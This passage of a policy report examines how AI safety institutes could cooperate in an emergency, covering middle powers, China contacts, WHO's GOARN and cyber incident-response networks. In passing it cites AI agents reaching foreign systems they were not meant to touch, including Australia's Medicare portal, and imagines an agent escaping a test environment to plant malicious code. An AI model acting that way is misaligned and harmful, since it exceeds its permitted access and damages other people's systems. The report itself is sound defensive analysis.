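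Developers might also become more cautious about what they share. GCHQ and the NSA protect their own countries' computers and also break into foreign ones, so a newly discovered flaw can be useful to them until someone fixes it. Both governments have procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, but a company usually can't see how they reached a decision. UK AISI already works with Britain's security agencies, and developers have continued to give it models, so the risk is easy to exaggerate, but closer and more visible ties could still make developers less willing to share.

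Other institutes could lose trust for a different reason. If South Korea's institute lent graders to a British test and later learned that the results had gone to four other countries but not to South Korea, it would probably be less willing to help next time.

Five Eyes also depends heavily on the United States. Westminster Brief reports that in a House of Lords debate in December 2025, a member asked whether Britain should rely less on others if an ally leaks or withholds intelligence. The respondent stressed the importance of independent intelligence gathering and called Australia, Canada and New Zealand critical partners. Those three countries could replace little of what Britain gets from the United States on AI, because the companies with the most capable models are American.

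### Middle powers acting together

The alternative is for middle powers to organise their own help. These countries have considerable resources but far less power than the United States or China. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for them to coordinate more closely, as the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* recounts. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work on Mythos.

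Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that a middle power could align itself with the United States or China in return for access to technology, but that this would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The British think tank published the paper on 3 June, nine days before the American export order cut off even Britain.

Chatham House would rather see middle powers coordinate, and it proposes building on the Network. Although it acknowledges that the Network was not designed for political action, it wants the Network to share threat information and support cross-border response teams. It also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places for emergency backchannels. Middle powers would have some bargaining power as a bloc because AI companies want trusting customers and stable markets. The EU's experience supports this. After talks, Anthropic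 offered it access to Mythos, and OpenAI decided to give the Commission access to its cyber model. Kenya alone would have little chance of getting such an offer.

These countries could already do a good deal without American permission. Any of them can download an open-weight model, so Britain could test the model's hacking skills while Singapore organised tests in other languages. They could test the public version of a closed model in the same way. Unreleased American models would be much harder to test. The EU could try to use its legal powers once a model was on the European market, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules allow exchanges with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, and most institutes are not regulators.

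Several middle powers could together afford a serious testing team, since UK AISI costs about $80 million a year. Competing in the AI industry costs far more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition could match this.

American opposition could be a bigger problem. According to Brookings, Washington might respond to an independent effort by placing conditions on advanced chips or applying pressure through security relationships. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter that warned signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, against joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department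 would send it. A group that only tested models would probably cause less alarm, particularly if it shared its results with CAISI.

The middle powers also disagree among themselves. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, while Japan and South Korea had already joined. In a crisis, Japan might put its alliance with the United States first, while the AI Office might want to restrict the American model that caused it. Britain will have a chance to bring these governments together during its G20 presidency. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain will need both the United States and China to secure global safeguards against losing control of AI.

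## Crisis contact with Chinese AI safety bodies

Neither Five Eyes nor NATO gives its members a way to consult China about an AI emergency, and China doesn't belong to the Network. Yet Chinese companies release many of the most capable open-weight models, which people use worldwide. If one of these were the model that gives out attack code, some of the people who knew it best would be in China. A Western institute would have to decide whether to call them, whom to call and how much to say.

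### Whom a Western institute would call

The closest counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a coalition of existing Chinese research organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

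The association has some influence over developers. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to test their models before release and to deal with vulnerabilities promptly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated version of these commitments followed in July 2025, at a session the association convened, and that five more companies signed. But the commitments are voluntary, and the association has no known power to make a company hand over a model.

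CAICT is probably the best place to take a technical question. It is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and runs its own evaluations. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. A foreign institute in the earlier example would want to know almost exactly that.

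| Body | Status | Likely use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of research institutions | Finding the right expert or developer |
| CAICT | Think tank inside a ministry | Testing a model's hacking skills |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research laboratory | Testing for biological, chemical and cyber misuse |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | University policy institute | Informal contact with policy experts |
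| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulator | Making a company act |
| CNCERT | National cyber emergency team | Dealing with attacks on computer networks |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Ministry | Formal messages between governments |

A caller would probably need to reach both a laboratory and a regulator. CAICT could say whether it had seen the same behaviour. Companies must register with the Cyberspace Administration any public-facing models that could influence opinion, and the agency could press the developer to fix the version it hosts. Neither body could recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

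Two documented links between Britain and Chinese experts came through wider international projects. Britain invited Chinese officials to some meetings at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. UK AISI later ran the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI safety, whose panel of government nominees included a Chinese scientist. Testers from the two countries did not examine a model together in either project. It is unclear whether UK AISI has a regular contact at any Chinese laboratory. Such a contact might have helped in July 2026, when hosting arrangements limited the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

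### China's own emergency planning

In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. At a Politburo study session that April, President Xi Jinping called on the country to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". In a white paper on national security, the government then promised a "rapid, effective response" to risks from new technologies such as AI.

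Zhang and colleagues, who quote these texts, think the comparison with natural disasters suggests that the authorities are considering catastrophes as well as faulty software. That seems plausible, but listing a subject doesn't mean that anyone has started preparing for it.

The practical instructions for companies are in a guide that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued in final form in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four severity levels. It follows the four phases that Chinese law sets out for any emergency: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

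In the attack-code example, the company's monitoring software might detect a wave of similar requests. Staff would then rate the incident's severity, stop the model from answering and later review how they had handled it. This only works if the company runs the model. If someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the company can't see the requests or the answers.

Most Chinese rules still deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. To prepare for more severe risks, Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require "frontier safety policies", an idea they first circulated in November 2025 under the title *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Each developer would state in advance how it will test for dangerous abilities, which results will trigger extra safeguards and what those safeguards will be, then repeat the tests at set intervals.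 The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a similar voluntary framework. Under it, approaching a "yellow line" calls for more safeguards and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop further development or release.

The paper compares its proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, because they would make an emergency less likely but do little to manage one that had already started. A foreign institute could still benefit from them, because "this model has crossed your red line for hacking" is a much clearer message than "this model worries us".

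### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but most of the details are missing. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous round took place two years earlier.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and an AI dialogue, whose next meeting is due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the administration's term "super intelligence". Each statement has only one sentence on the channel.

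Neither statement specifies what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed this out at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the gap remained in mid-November. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the public material also left out who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States, while China has not clearly named anyone to take the calls. Wang expects China to resist any threshold that Washington sets alone.

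Chinese state media noticed much the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The last demand is the most ambitious, because governments rarely accept penalties for failing to warn a rival.

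The two sides could base a threshold on existing standards. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. China could propose the top levels of its own severity scale.

Little seems to have happened since September. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but China's public summary did not list this. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent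 announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this but does not mention the incident channel.

On 24 November, the caption to Abiri's (2026) Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still listed the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that the talks took place or that the channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

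Wang recounts a CNN story that illustrates a possible use for such a line. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. Wang suspects that this prompted the agreement, because CNN published the story two days before the September negotiations. That seems doubtful because the leaders had already agreed on AI talks in May and neither government has linked the two.

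In that case, the two militaries would have needed to talk about a ship, without anyone having to analyse a model. They may soon have a better way to do that, as China's foreign ministry announced a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel would matter more if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government portal, as one did to Australia's Medicare portal. Beijing might take the break-in for an American attack, and someone would have to explain quickly what the agent was and whether it was still running. CAISI could help explain this, but neither government has announced a role for it.

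### The arguments for and against contact

The incidents of 2026 are a good argument for contact. OpenAI's agents reached systems in Australia and Germany that OpenAI had never meant them to touch, and agents could reach systems in China in the same way. Chinese models also matter to people who have never dealt with a Chinese company. Hugging Face, for example, used one to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In figures Wang cites from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models handle about three times as much text as American ones. These figures exaggerate the Chinese share of all AI use, because many customers buy directly from the American companies. Still, a fault in a popular Chinese model would plainly be a problem for other countries.

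One argument against contact is the risk of espionage. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and CAICT is part of a ministry. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the United States also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, which China denies. Bessent also claims that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. A test of how well a model can break into a network would be as useful to an army as to a safety institute.

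Chinese officials could make a similar case about the West. A Chinese laboratory that told UK AISI about a weakness in a Chinese model would have to assume that GCHQ might hear about it.

Another objection is that neither side can check much of what the other tells it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results. If it told a foreign institute that a model was safe, the institute could test the public weights but could not check what DeepSeek had done internally.

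Working closely with a Chinese laboratory, even on something harmless, could also make American developers and the White House more cautious about giving UK AISI early access to models.

These objections apply strongly to discussions of a secret test or an unreleased American model, but much less to a phone call reporting that an agent has escaped.

### Four kinds of cooperation

| What they would exchange | What the recipient would gain | What the sender would reveal |
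|---|---|---|
| Notice that an incident has occurred | Time to protect its systems; less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | That something went wrong, and roughly where |
| Technical indicators, such as an agent's internet addresses | A way to search its own networks | What the sender can detect |
| Analysis of a public model | More testers and languages; results it can repeat | Some test methods, and how skilled the testers are |
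| Dangerous findings, such as working attack code | A fuller view of the danger | A weapon that the recipient could use |

**A notice** is the least demanding form of contact. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory entered a British hospital's network, China could tell Britain when it happened, what kind of system was affected and whether the agent was still active. The admission would embarrass China and might hurt its companies abroad, but it would also make British retaliation less likely. Britain would face the same trade-off in notifying China about a British agent in a Chinese network.

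A notice could be false, because a government that had attacked on purpose could call the attack an accident. The recipient should therefore treat a notice as a reason to check its systems, not as proof of what happened.

Technical indicators, such as the addresses, account names and files that the agent used, make such checks possible. Defenders in the other country could search their own records for them within hours. Sharing the indicators would also reveal how much of the agent's activity the sender had noticed. This hardly matters after an accident, but if a state's hackers were behind the agent, they could learn from the list what to change. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggests that the two countries start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would suit clear accidents, although in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident was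 accidental.

**Joint analysis of a public model** takes more work than sending an alert, but it requires less trust in one respect, because each institute could repeat the other's work. If the model has open weights, CAICT and UK AISI could download the same file, confirm that their copies match and run the same public tests. CAICT could test in Chinese and UK AISI in English, since a safeguard might work in only one language. Britain might also gain a contact at the developer, and China would learn how foreign testers had found a fault in one of its products. Both institutes could keep their private tests out of the joint work.

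This option depends on Chinese models remaining available abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models, while the United States was considering whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. If China withheld its best models, the two sides would have fewer models to examine together.

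**Dangerous findings** should stay out of any standing arrangement. A working jailbreak that gets a model to help make biological weapons, or an unpatched flaw in power-station software, would be too useful to the recipient's armed forces. The difficult case is a fault in a Chinese developer's model, because the developer can't easily repair it without the details. UK AISI could tell only the developer, but the finding might not stay private, because since 2021 Chinese companies have had to report vulnerabilities in their software and network products to the industry ministry within two days. UK AISI might do better to warn the likely victims and give the developer a general description of the problem.

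### A limited place in the Network

China did not sign the Seoul Statement, and it had no official national institute to send when the Network first met in November 2024. Adan and colleagues also expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government. The new association has partly made up for the lack of an institute, but the reluctance has probably grown, because CAISI now hopes to use the Network to "counter authoritarian influence".

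Beijing might not want to join on the terms available either. Its foreign ministry prefers to give the United Nations the central role in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports that in November a ministry spokeswoman criticised closed and exclusive groupings on AI. She was answering a question about an American supply-chain agreement, but she could easily have said the same about the Network.

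Adan and colleagues suggest two ways of including China without full membership. It could become an associate member, able to join working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. Or the members could admit particular Chinese institutions or scientists as observers for a single project. Adan and colleagues name CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua's governance institute as possible counterparts, as well as individuals such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Just Security's proposed rapid response network would go further and include China from the start.

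Observer status seems more realistic than associate membership. A government that insists on equal treatment is unlikely to accept a seat without a vote, whereas a laboratory can take part in a project without its government conceding anything. If the work went badly, the project would end. But an observer could not make commitments on behalf of the Chinese state. In a crisis, the Shanghai AI Laboratory might confirm a British test result overnight but could not promise that the regulator would act on it.

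The United States could probably block even this, since the Network usually works by consensus. If it did, Britain or Singapore could invite a Chinese laboratory to a small project of their own. A good subject would be a shared definition of an AI incident, which Adan and colleagues list among the information that institutes can exchange at very low risk. The definition would reveal nothing about anyone's models, and the United States and China still need one for their incident line.

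## The WHO outbreak network as a model for lending experts

China is outside the AI Network but takes part in a much older arrangement for lending specialists. The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated since April 2000, sends experts to countries that ask for help with an outbreak or another health emergency. *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) reports that GOARN had sent 3,635 experts on 184 operations in 118 countries and territories by the end of 2024. In the recorded deployments involving WHO's Western Pacific region, China received 65 experts and sent six.

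GOARN's members are institutions rather than whole governments. They include health ministries, public health agencies, universities, laboratories and charities. The network began with 60 members and had more than 390 by August 2026, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026). A steering committee of 21 representatives, 20 of them from partner institutions, approves new members and the work plan. A support team at WHO's headquarters in Geneva runs the missions.

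### From request to return

Suppose Fiji has a measles outbreak and too few epidemiologists. Its health ministry and WHO work out what help it needs, then draft a request that describes the outbreak, the skills required, the urgency and the likely length of the stay. The support team posts the request on an online platform, and a contact person at each partner institution looks for suitable colleagues.

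Partners don't have to offer anyone. When they do, the contacts upload the offers with each candidate's CV and available dates. The support team drops candidates who don't meet the requirements and passes the others to Fiji through WHO's local offices. The country's own authorities make the final choice (Salmon, Brinkwirth and colleagues, 2024, *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic*).

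The successful candidate signs a WHO consultant's contract worth one US dollar. According to WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), the organization pays for an economy-class flight and a daily allowance for food, lodging and local transport, while the home institution keeps paying the expert's salary and usual insurance. Salmon and Effler add that the home institution should find someone to cover the expert's normal work.

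Under the 2018 terms, WHO's insurance pays up to $50,000 for an accident or emergency illness, including up to $10,000 for medical evacuation. If the expert dies in an accident, it pays three times a reference salary, or about $437,000. The premium is $1.30 a day. Before leaving, the expert has a medical check-up, takes an online course about the mission and completes two United Nations security courses.

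In Fiji, the health ministry leads the expert's work and WHO's local team supervises it. The WHO office's rules override those of the expert's employer, and the expert may not publish findings without clearance. At the end, the expert writes a report. Once the person in charge of the response has cleared it, the ministry, WHO and GOARN's partners can usually read it.

A posting typically lasts four to eight weeks, according to WHO's internal manual, and the average since 2000 works out at 33 days. GOARN does not appear to publish how long experts typically take to arrive after a request. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, reports that WHO assesses the risk, releases funds and activates its response networks within 48 hours of an emergency. After that, the expert still has to go through selection, a medical check and perhaps a visa application.

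These terms settle several matters that the AI institutes' agreements leave open, such as who gives a visiting expert orders, who pays and what the expert may tell people at home. The same terms apply to everyone, so Fiji and Australia don't have to negotiate their own during an outbreak.

### SARS and Ebola in West Africa

GOARN's first big test was SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread from southern China to Hong Kong, Viet Nam, Singapore and beyond in early 2003. Salmon and Effler report 78 deployments in response, 56 of them from outside the Western Pacific. WHO also linked eleven laboratories in a virtual network. The laboratories worked from their own sites, compared results every day and identified a new coronavirus as the cause within about a month. WHO declared the outbreak contained in July 2003, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

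The laboratory network is probably a better model for AI institutes than the travelling experts, because specialists in many countries could analyse the same material without travelling once they had received it. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that Chinese officials' initial lack of cooperation had delayed WHO's response, and that WHO had been short of resources. An institute waiting for a developer's logs would face a similar delay.

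An independent evaluation commissioned by the steering committee concluded that GOARN was capable and effective over its first nine years. SARS made it look somewhat more effective than it was, because the disease was relatively easy to stop. People with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill, whereas some diseases spread before anyone has symptoms.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa went far worse. WHO publicly reported the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and by 20 June GOARN had made 77 deployments to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, nearly the same number as for SARS. Even so, the epidemic was out of control that summer, and WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. More than 28,000 people caught the disease and over 11,000 died.

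In 2015 an independent panel set up by WHO and led by Barbara Stocking criticised the delay in declaring an emergency. It concluded that WHO lacked both the capacity and the organisational culture for a full emergency response. WHO then created a contingency fund and a single emergencies programme.

The panel mainly criticized WHO, not the lent experts, but the experts could not have made up for what was missing. Half of the 408 deployments in Salmon and Effler's regional record were for epidemiology and surveillance, and another 53 were for laboratory work. West Africa also needed nurses, treatment beds, vehicles and safe burials on a scale that a few dozen advisers couldn't supply. Similarly, in an AI emergency, borrowed testers might find out within a day how a model's attack code works, while the hospitals and power companies at risk still lacked the staff to repair their systems.

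### When every country needs its own experts

Most of the world's epidemiologists were free to travel during SARS and Ebola, but not during COVID-19. Between January 2020 and May 2023, GOARN sent 249 experts to 46 countries and territories for the pandemic. That is about 75 a year, or half its long-run average of roughly 147, though GOARN was also sending people to other emergencies.

Deployments to the Western Pacific fell from 24 in the first quarter of 2020 to two in the second. Salmon and colleagues note that the drop coincided with border closures and travel restrictions, so it may not reflect less willingness to lend experts. Such barriers would not stop an AI tester from reading logs held in another country. Deployments then partly recovered, with 30 in 2021 and 24 in 2022.

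A more worrying finding for the AI institutes is that senior experts who would normally have gone abroad had to stay and work on the response at home. Many of the people partners offered instead lacked the required experience, and GOARN sent some who had hardly worked in an international outbreak before. Countries also wanted longer stays as the pandemic went on, which ruled out more candidates. The median mission in the region lasted 36 days and the longest 139.

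An AI crisis could easily resemble COVID-19 in this respect. If a popular model starts giving out attack code, it will do so in all ten jurisdictions on the same day, and each government will want its best testers at home. A break-in at one agency's system, such as the Medicare portal, is more like an ordinary outbreak, because only one country is in trouble and the others can spare people. So lending might work for more local incidents and fail for global ones, although governments would probably prefer it to work for the global ones.

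GOARN's partial solution was remote help. When borders reopened, two experts travelled to the Federated States of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, and a senior colleague with long field experience advised them remotely. Salmon and colleagues recommend providing more remote support, keeping lists of people who are ready to go, and drawing on neighbouring countries first. An experienced tester in London could review logs from Canberra and Nairobi on the same afternoon. This would save travel time, but the tester's hours would still be limited, so somebody would have to decide whether Canberra or Nairobi came first.

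### What the American withdrawal cost

GOARN has also lost the cooperation of one of its largest contributors. AllSides' *CDC ordered to stop working with WHO immediately* (2025) reports that in January 2025 an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told all staff working with WHO to stop at once. Experts had expected a gradual exit and warned that the order would set back work on outbreaks of Marburg virus and mpox in Africa. In June 2026, the export order similarly cut off British testers' access to Anthropic's newest models overnight.

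The United States' withdrawal from WHO became final on 22 January 2026. According to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), it had by then stopped its funding, withdrawn its personnel and begun replacing joint work with direct deals with other countries. The statement accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and lacking independence from its member states' political influence. An international coordinator is therefore neutral only as long as its most powerful members accept that it is.

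CDC had supplied 38 of the 408 deployments in the Western Pacific record, more than any other partner except WHO's own regional office. It had also assigned several staff to Go.Data, a GOARN-coordinated tool for collecting and analysing outbreak data. allAfrica reported that WHO had lost its largest funder and planned to cut about 2,300 jobs, a quarter of its workforce, by summer 2026.

Within three weeks of the US exit from the WHO, California, Illinois, New York State and New York City had joined GOARN or announced that they would (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). They could do so because GOARN admits institutions below the national level. They can't replace CDC's foreign offices, but they keep some American expertise available to the network. The AI Network has no similar route for states or cities, since its members are nine countries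 and the EU.

An Ebola epidemic tested the weakened system four months later. In mid-May 2026, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention declared an outbreak of the Bundibugyo strain in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO sent people, supplies and equipment, and released millions of dollars from an emergency fund, according to The Intercept (2026). But this help was not enough. Late that month, Emirates 24/7's *Ebola outbreak in Congo outpaces global response* cited documents from a coordination meeting showing that health workers had found and followed up only 7% of 1,261 people who might have caught the virus.

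In June a WHO official rated the response "about three or four" out of ten, according to a UN News report carried in allAfrica's *Ebola in DR Congo* (2026). By 17 November the outbreak had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026).

Many health officials partly blamed the American withdrawal and wider funding cuts. They may be right, but the epidemic is poor evidence of how much the withdrawal mattered. The Express Tribune (2026) notes that no vaccine or treatment exists for this strain, and responders also lacked basic supplies and the trust of local people. The United States was also still helping in its own way. KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* reports that the CDC already had 30 people in the Congo, most of them hundreds of miles from the outbreak, and about 100 in Uganda.

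By late July, Uganda had announced an end to local transmission after 20 confirmed cases, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). CDC's larger presence there may have helped, but Uganda's outbreak was also far smaller.

### GOARN and the institutes compared

| Feature | GOARN | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of experts | More than 390 institutions | Ten members, most with small staffs |
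| Coordinator | A permanent WHO team | Britain, which also has its own institute to run |
| Right to ask | Countries ask through WHO; partners may decline | No published emergency procedure |
| Standing funds | WHO's emergency fund; employers keep paying salaries | None announced |
| Training | Compulsory online courses; courses for team leaders since 2005 | No joint emergency training announced |
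| Regular contact | Weekly meetings | Occasional meetings and workshops |
| Access on arrival | The health ministry can open hospitals, laboratories and records | The developer often has to agree |

The International Health Regulations, which bind WHO's member states, require WHO to help a country that requests it. This help can include assembling a team, but the Regulations don't require any partner to supply the people. GOARN has still sent experts to outbreaks for more than two decades. The AI Network's wording, under which members "may" share results, therefore doesn't rule out lending. The more basic problem is that nobody has the job of answering a member's request and passing it to the others.

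Weekly meetings also matter, because an official who hears from a foreign colleague every week is more likely to call that colleague about something odd than one who last met them at a conference months ago.

The difference in size is harder to fix. GOARN's experts spent about 121,000 days in the field between 2000 and 2024, which means about 13 were deployed on an average day. GOARN had about 310 partners at the end of that period, so this is roughly one deployed expert for every 23 institutions. At the same rate, ten AI institutes would have someone on loan less than half the time. The calculation is rough because GOARN was smaller in its early years and its deployments came in bursts, but it suggests that GOARN works partly because nearly all of its partners can decline any given request.

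Lending just a few experts can still be useful. Two visiting experts helped with a cholera outbreak in the Philippines in 2012, and five with leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, in 2009. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, partners in the Western Pacific supported nine experts on six missions. An AI institute that borrowed two people would be doing something normal by GOARN's standards.

GOARN found early on that many of its experts knew epidemiology or microbiology but few could lead an international team, so it began leadership courses. The AI institutes may have the same gap. Their joint exercises trained people to agree on prompts and settings over several months, but gave no one practice in directing five institutes when work is due the next morning.

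### Where the comparison fails

A government facing an outbreak controls most of what a visiting expert needs to see. The patients are in its hospitals, and its health ministry can let a foreign epidemiologist read their records and test their blood. In an AI crisis, the government controls only part of the evidence. Suppose criminals use attack code written by an AI model against a Kenyan bank, and Kenya borrows a tester from Singapore. Kenyan officials could show the tester the bank's logs. But the model's developer, probably based in the United States, would control the safeguards that failed, the records of who asked for the code, and the unreleased version of the model with the fix.

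GOARN's approach is therefore better suited to investigating an incident on the victim's side than to analysing the AI model involved. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could have shown a borrowed expert its own server records on the first day, but an agreement between governments like those used in health would not have given the expert access to OpenAI's records.

Countries can also withhold evidence in public health, as China did at first during SARS. In February 2026, WHO's members were still negotiating a system for sharing pathogen samples. However, investigators can often get a virus sample from the next country the virus reaches, while a closed AI model is available only from its developer, unless the developer lets others host it. The developer can also fix the version it hosts for all users at once, and health ministries have no equivalent way to fix a virus.

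AI experts also need to travel less. Epidemiologists often have to travel to visit clinics and find out how people caught the disease, but AI testers can usually help from home, so the institutes would rarely need GOARN's arrangements for flights, daily allowances and medical evacuation. Travel makes sense mainly when the evidence may not leave a secure building, or when the host needs someone to explain the findings to ministers in person.

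The insurance would also have to cover different risks. WHO's policy pays for the expert's own illness, injury or death. A visiting AI tester is more likely to damage a company's network than to fall ill, and the policy doesn't cover such damage. The one-dollar contract would be hard to copy because it makes the expert a consultant of an international body. The AI Network has no such body, so a tester lent to Kenya would have to work for Kenya, the home institute or Britain as coordinator.

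Adding AI to GOARN's duties would not solve this. In 2026, its Western Pacific partners listed cybersecurity among their most important skills gaps.

The AI institutes could enlarge their pool of experts as GOARN did, by admitting universities and non-profit groups. GOARN accepts any not-for-profit institution that can contribute to an emergency response. The same rule would admit METR, a non-profit, but exclude Irregular, which is a company. But the pool would be small, since relatively few people have spent months trying to break a frontier model's safeguards. Many of them work for the companies whose models the institutes would examine.

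## Cyber incident response as a template

Cyber defence resembles AI testing more closely than epidemiology does. In both fields, the evidence consists mostly of logs and code that specialists can study remotely, and private companies hold much of it. Governments have spent more than thirty years building ways to warn and help one another after a cyberattack, and the AI institutes could copy some of them.

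### Who tells whom

Suppose criminals use code written by an AI model to lock the computers of a hospital in Lyon. The hospital first tells France's national computer emergency team. EU law gives important organisations 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours for a fuller report. The team then sends technical indicators, including the digital fingerprints of the attackers' files, to other French hospitals and to teams abroad.

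If the French team needs a contact in a country it rarely deals with, it can find one through FIRST, a global association founded in 1990 for response teams. FIRST does not manage incidents or set deadlines. Existing members vouch for new ones, so a team that gets an urgent message from a member it doesn't know has some reason to trust it.

Inside the EU, the CSIRTs network links the national emergency teams, which are also called CSIRTs. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, links the officials who manage cyber crises. These officials would become involved if the attack closed hospitals in several countries and ministers needed a shared assessment of the damage.

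Police have their own channel for seeking help abroad under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which about 80 countries have joined. Each country keeps a contact point open day and night. French police could use this network to ask the United States to preserve a server's records before criminals delete them. Obtaining those records usually requires a separate legal request, which can take months.

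| Layer | What it passes on | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency team | Warnings, indicators, advice on repairs | Organisations at home, teams abroad | Within hours if the victim reports promptly |
| FIRST | Trusted contacts and common standards | Member teams worldwide | No deadline |
| CSIRTs network | Indicators and technical reports | National teams in the EU | Around the clock |
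| EU-CyCLONe | Assessments of impact, options for ministers | Crisis officials in the EU | As the crisis requires |
| Budapest Convention contact points | Requests to preserve evidence | Police and prosecutors in member countries | Around the clock; months for the evidence itself |

These networks need constant upkeep from their secretariats, and the AI Network has no secretariat. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the secretariats of both EU networks and pays for the CSIRTs network's secure tools, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). It had 15 posts for this and related work in 2025, the equivalent of 11.3 people after holidays, sick leave and other absences. ENISA concluded that the secretariat needed reinforcement, for example from national experts on loan.

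### Labels for an AI incident notice

Response teams mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely has to ask the sender first.

The table applies the labels to an imaginary notice about an AI agent that has left a British test environment and is trying to get malicious code into public software projects.

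| Label | Who may see the information | What the notice could contain |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people who receive it directly | The instructions that set off the behaviour |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The model's name, while the developer investigates |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | Accounts and internet addresses the agent used |
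| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | A warning to check the internet settings of similar tests |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to review recent contributions from unknown accounts |

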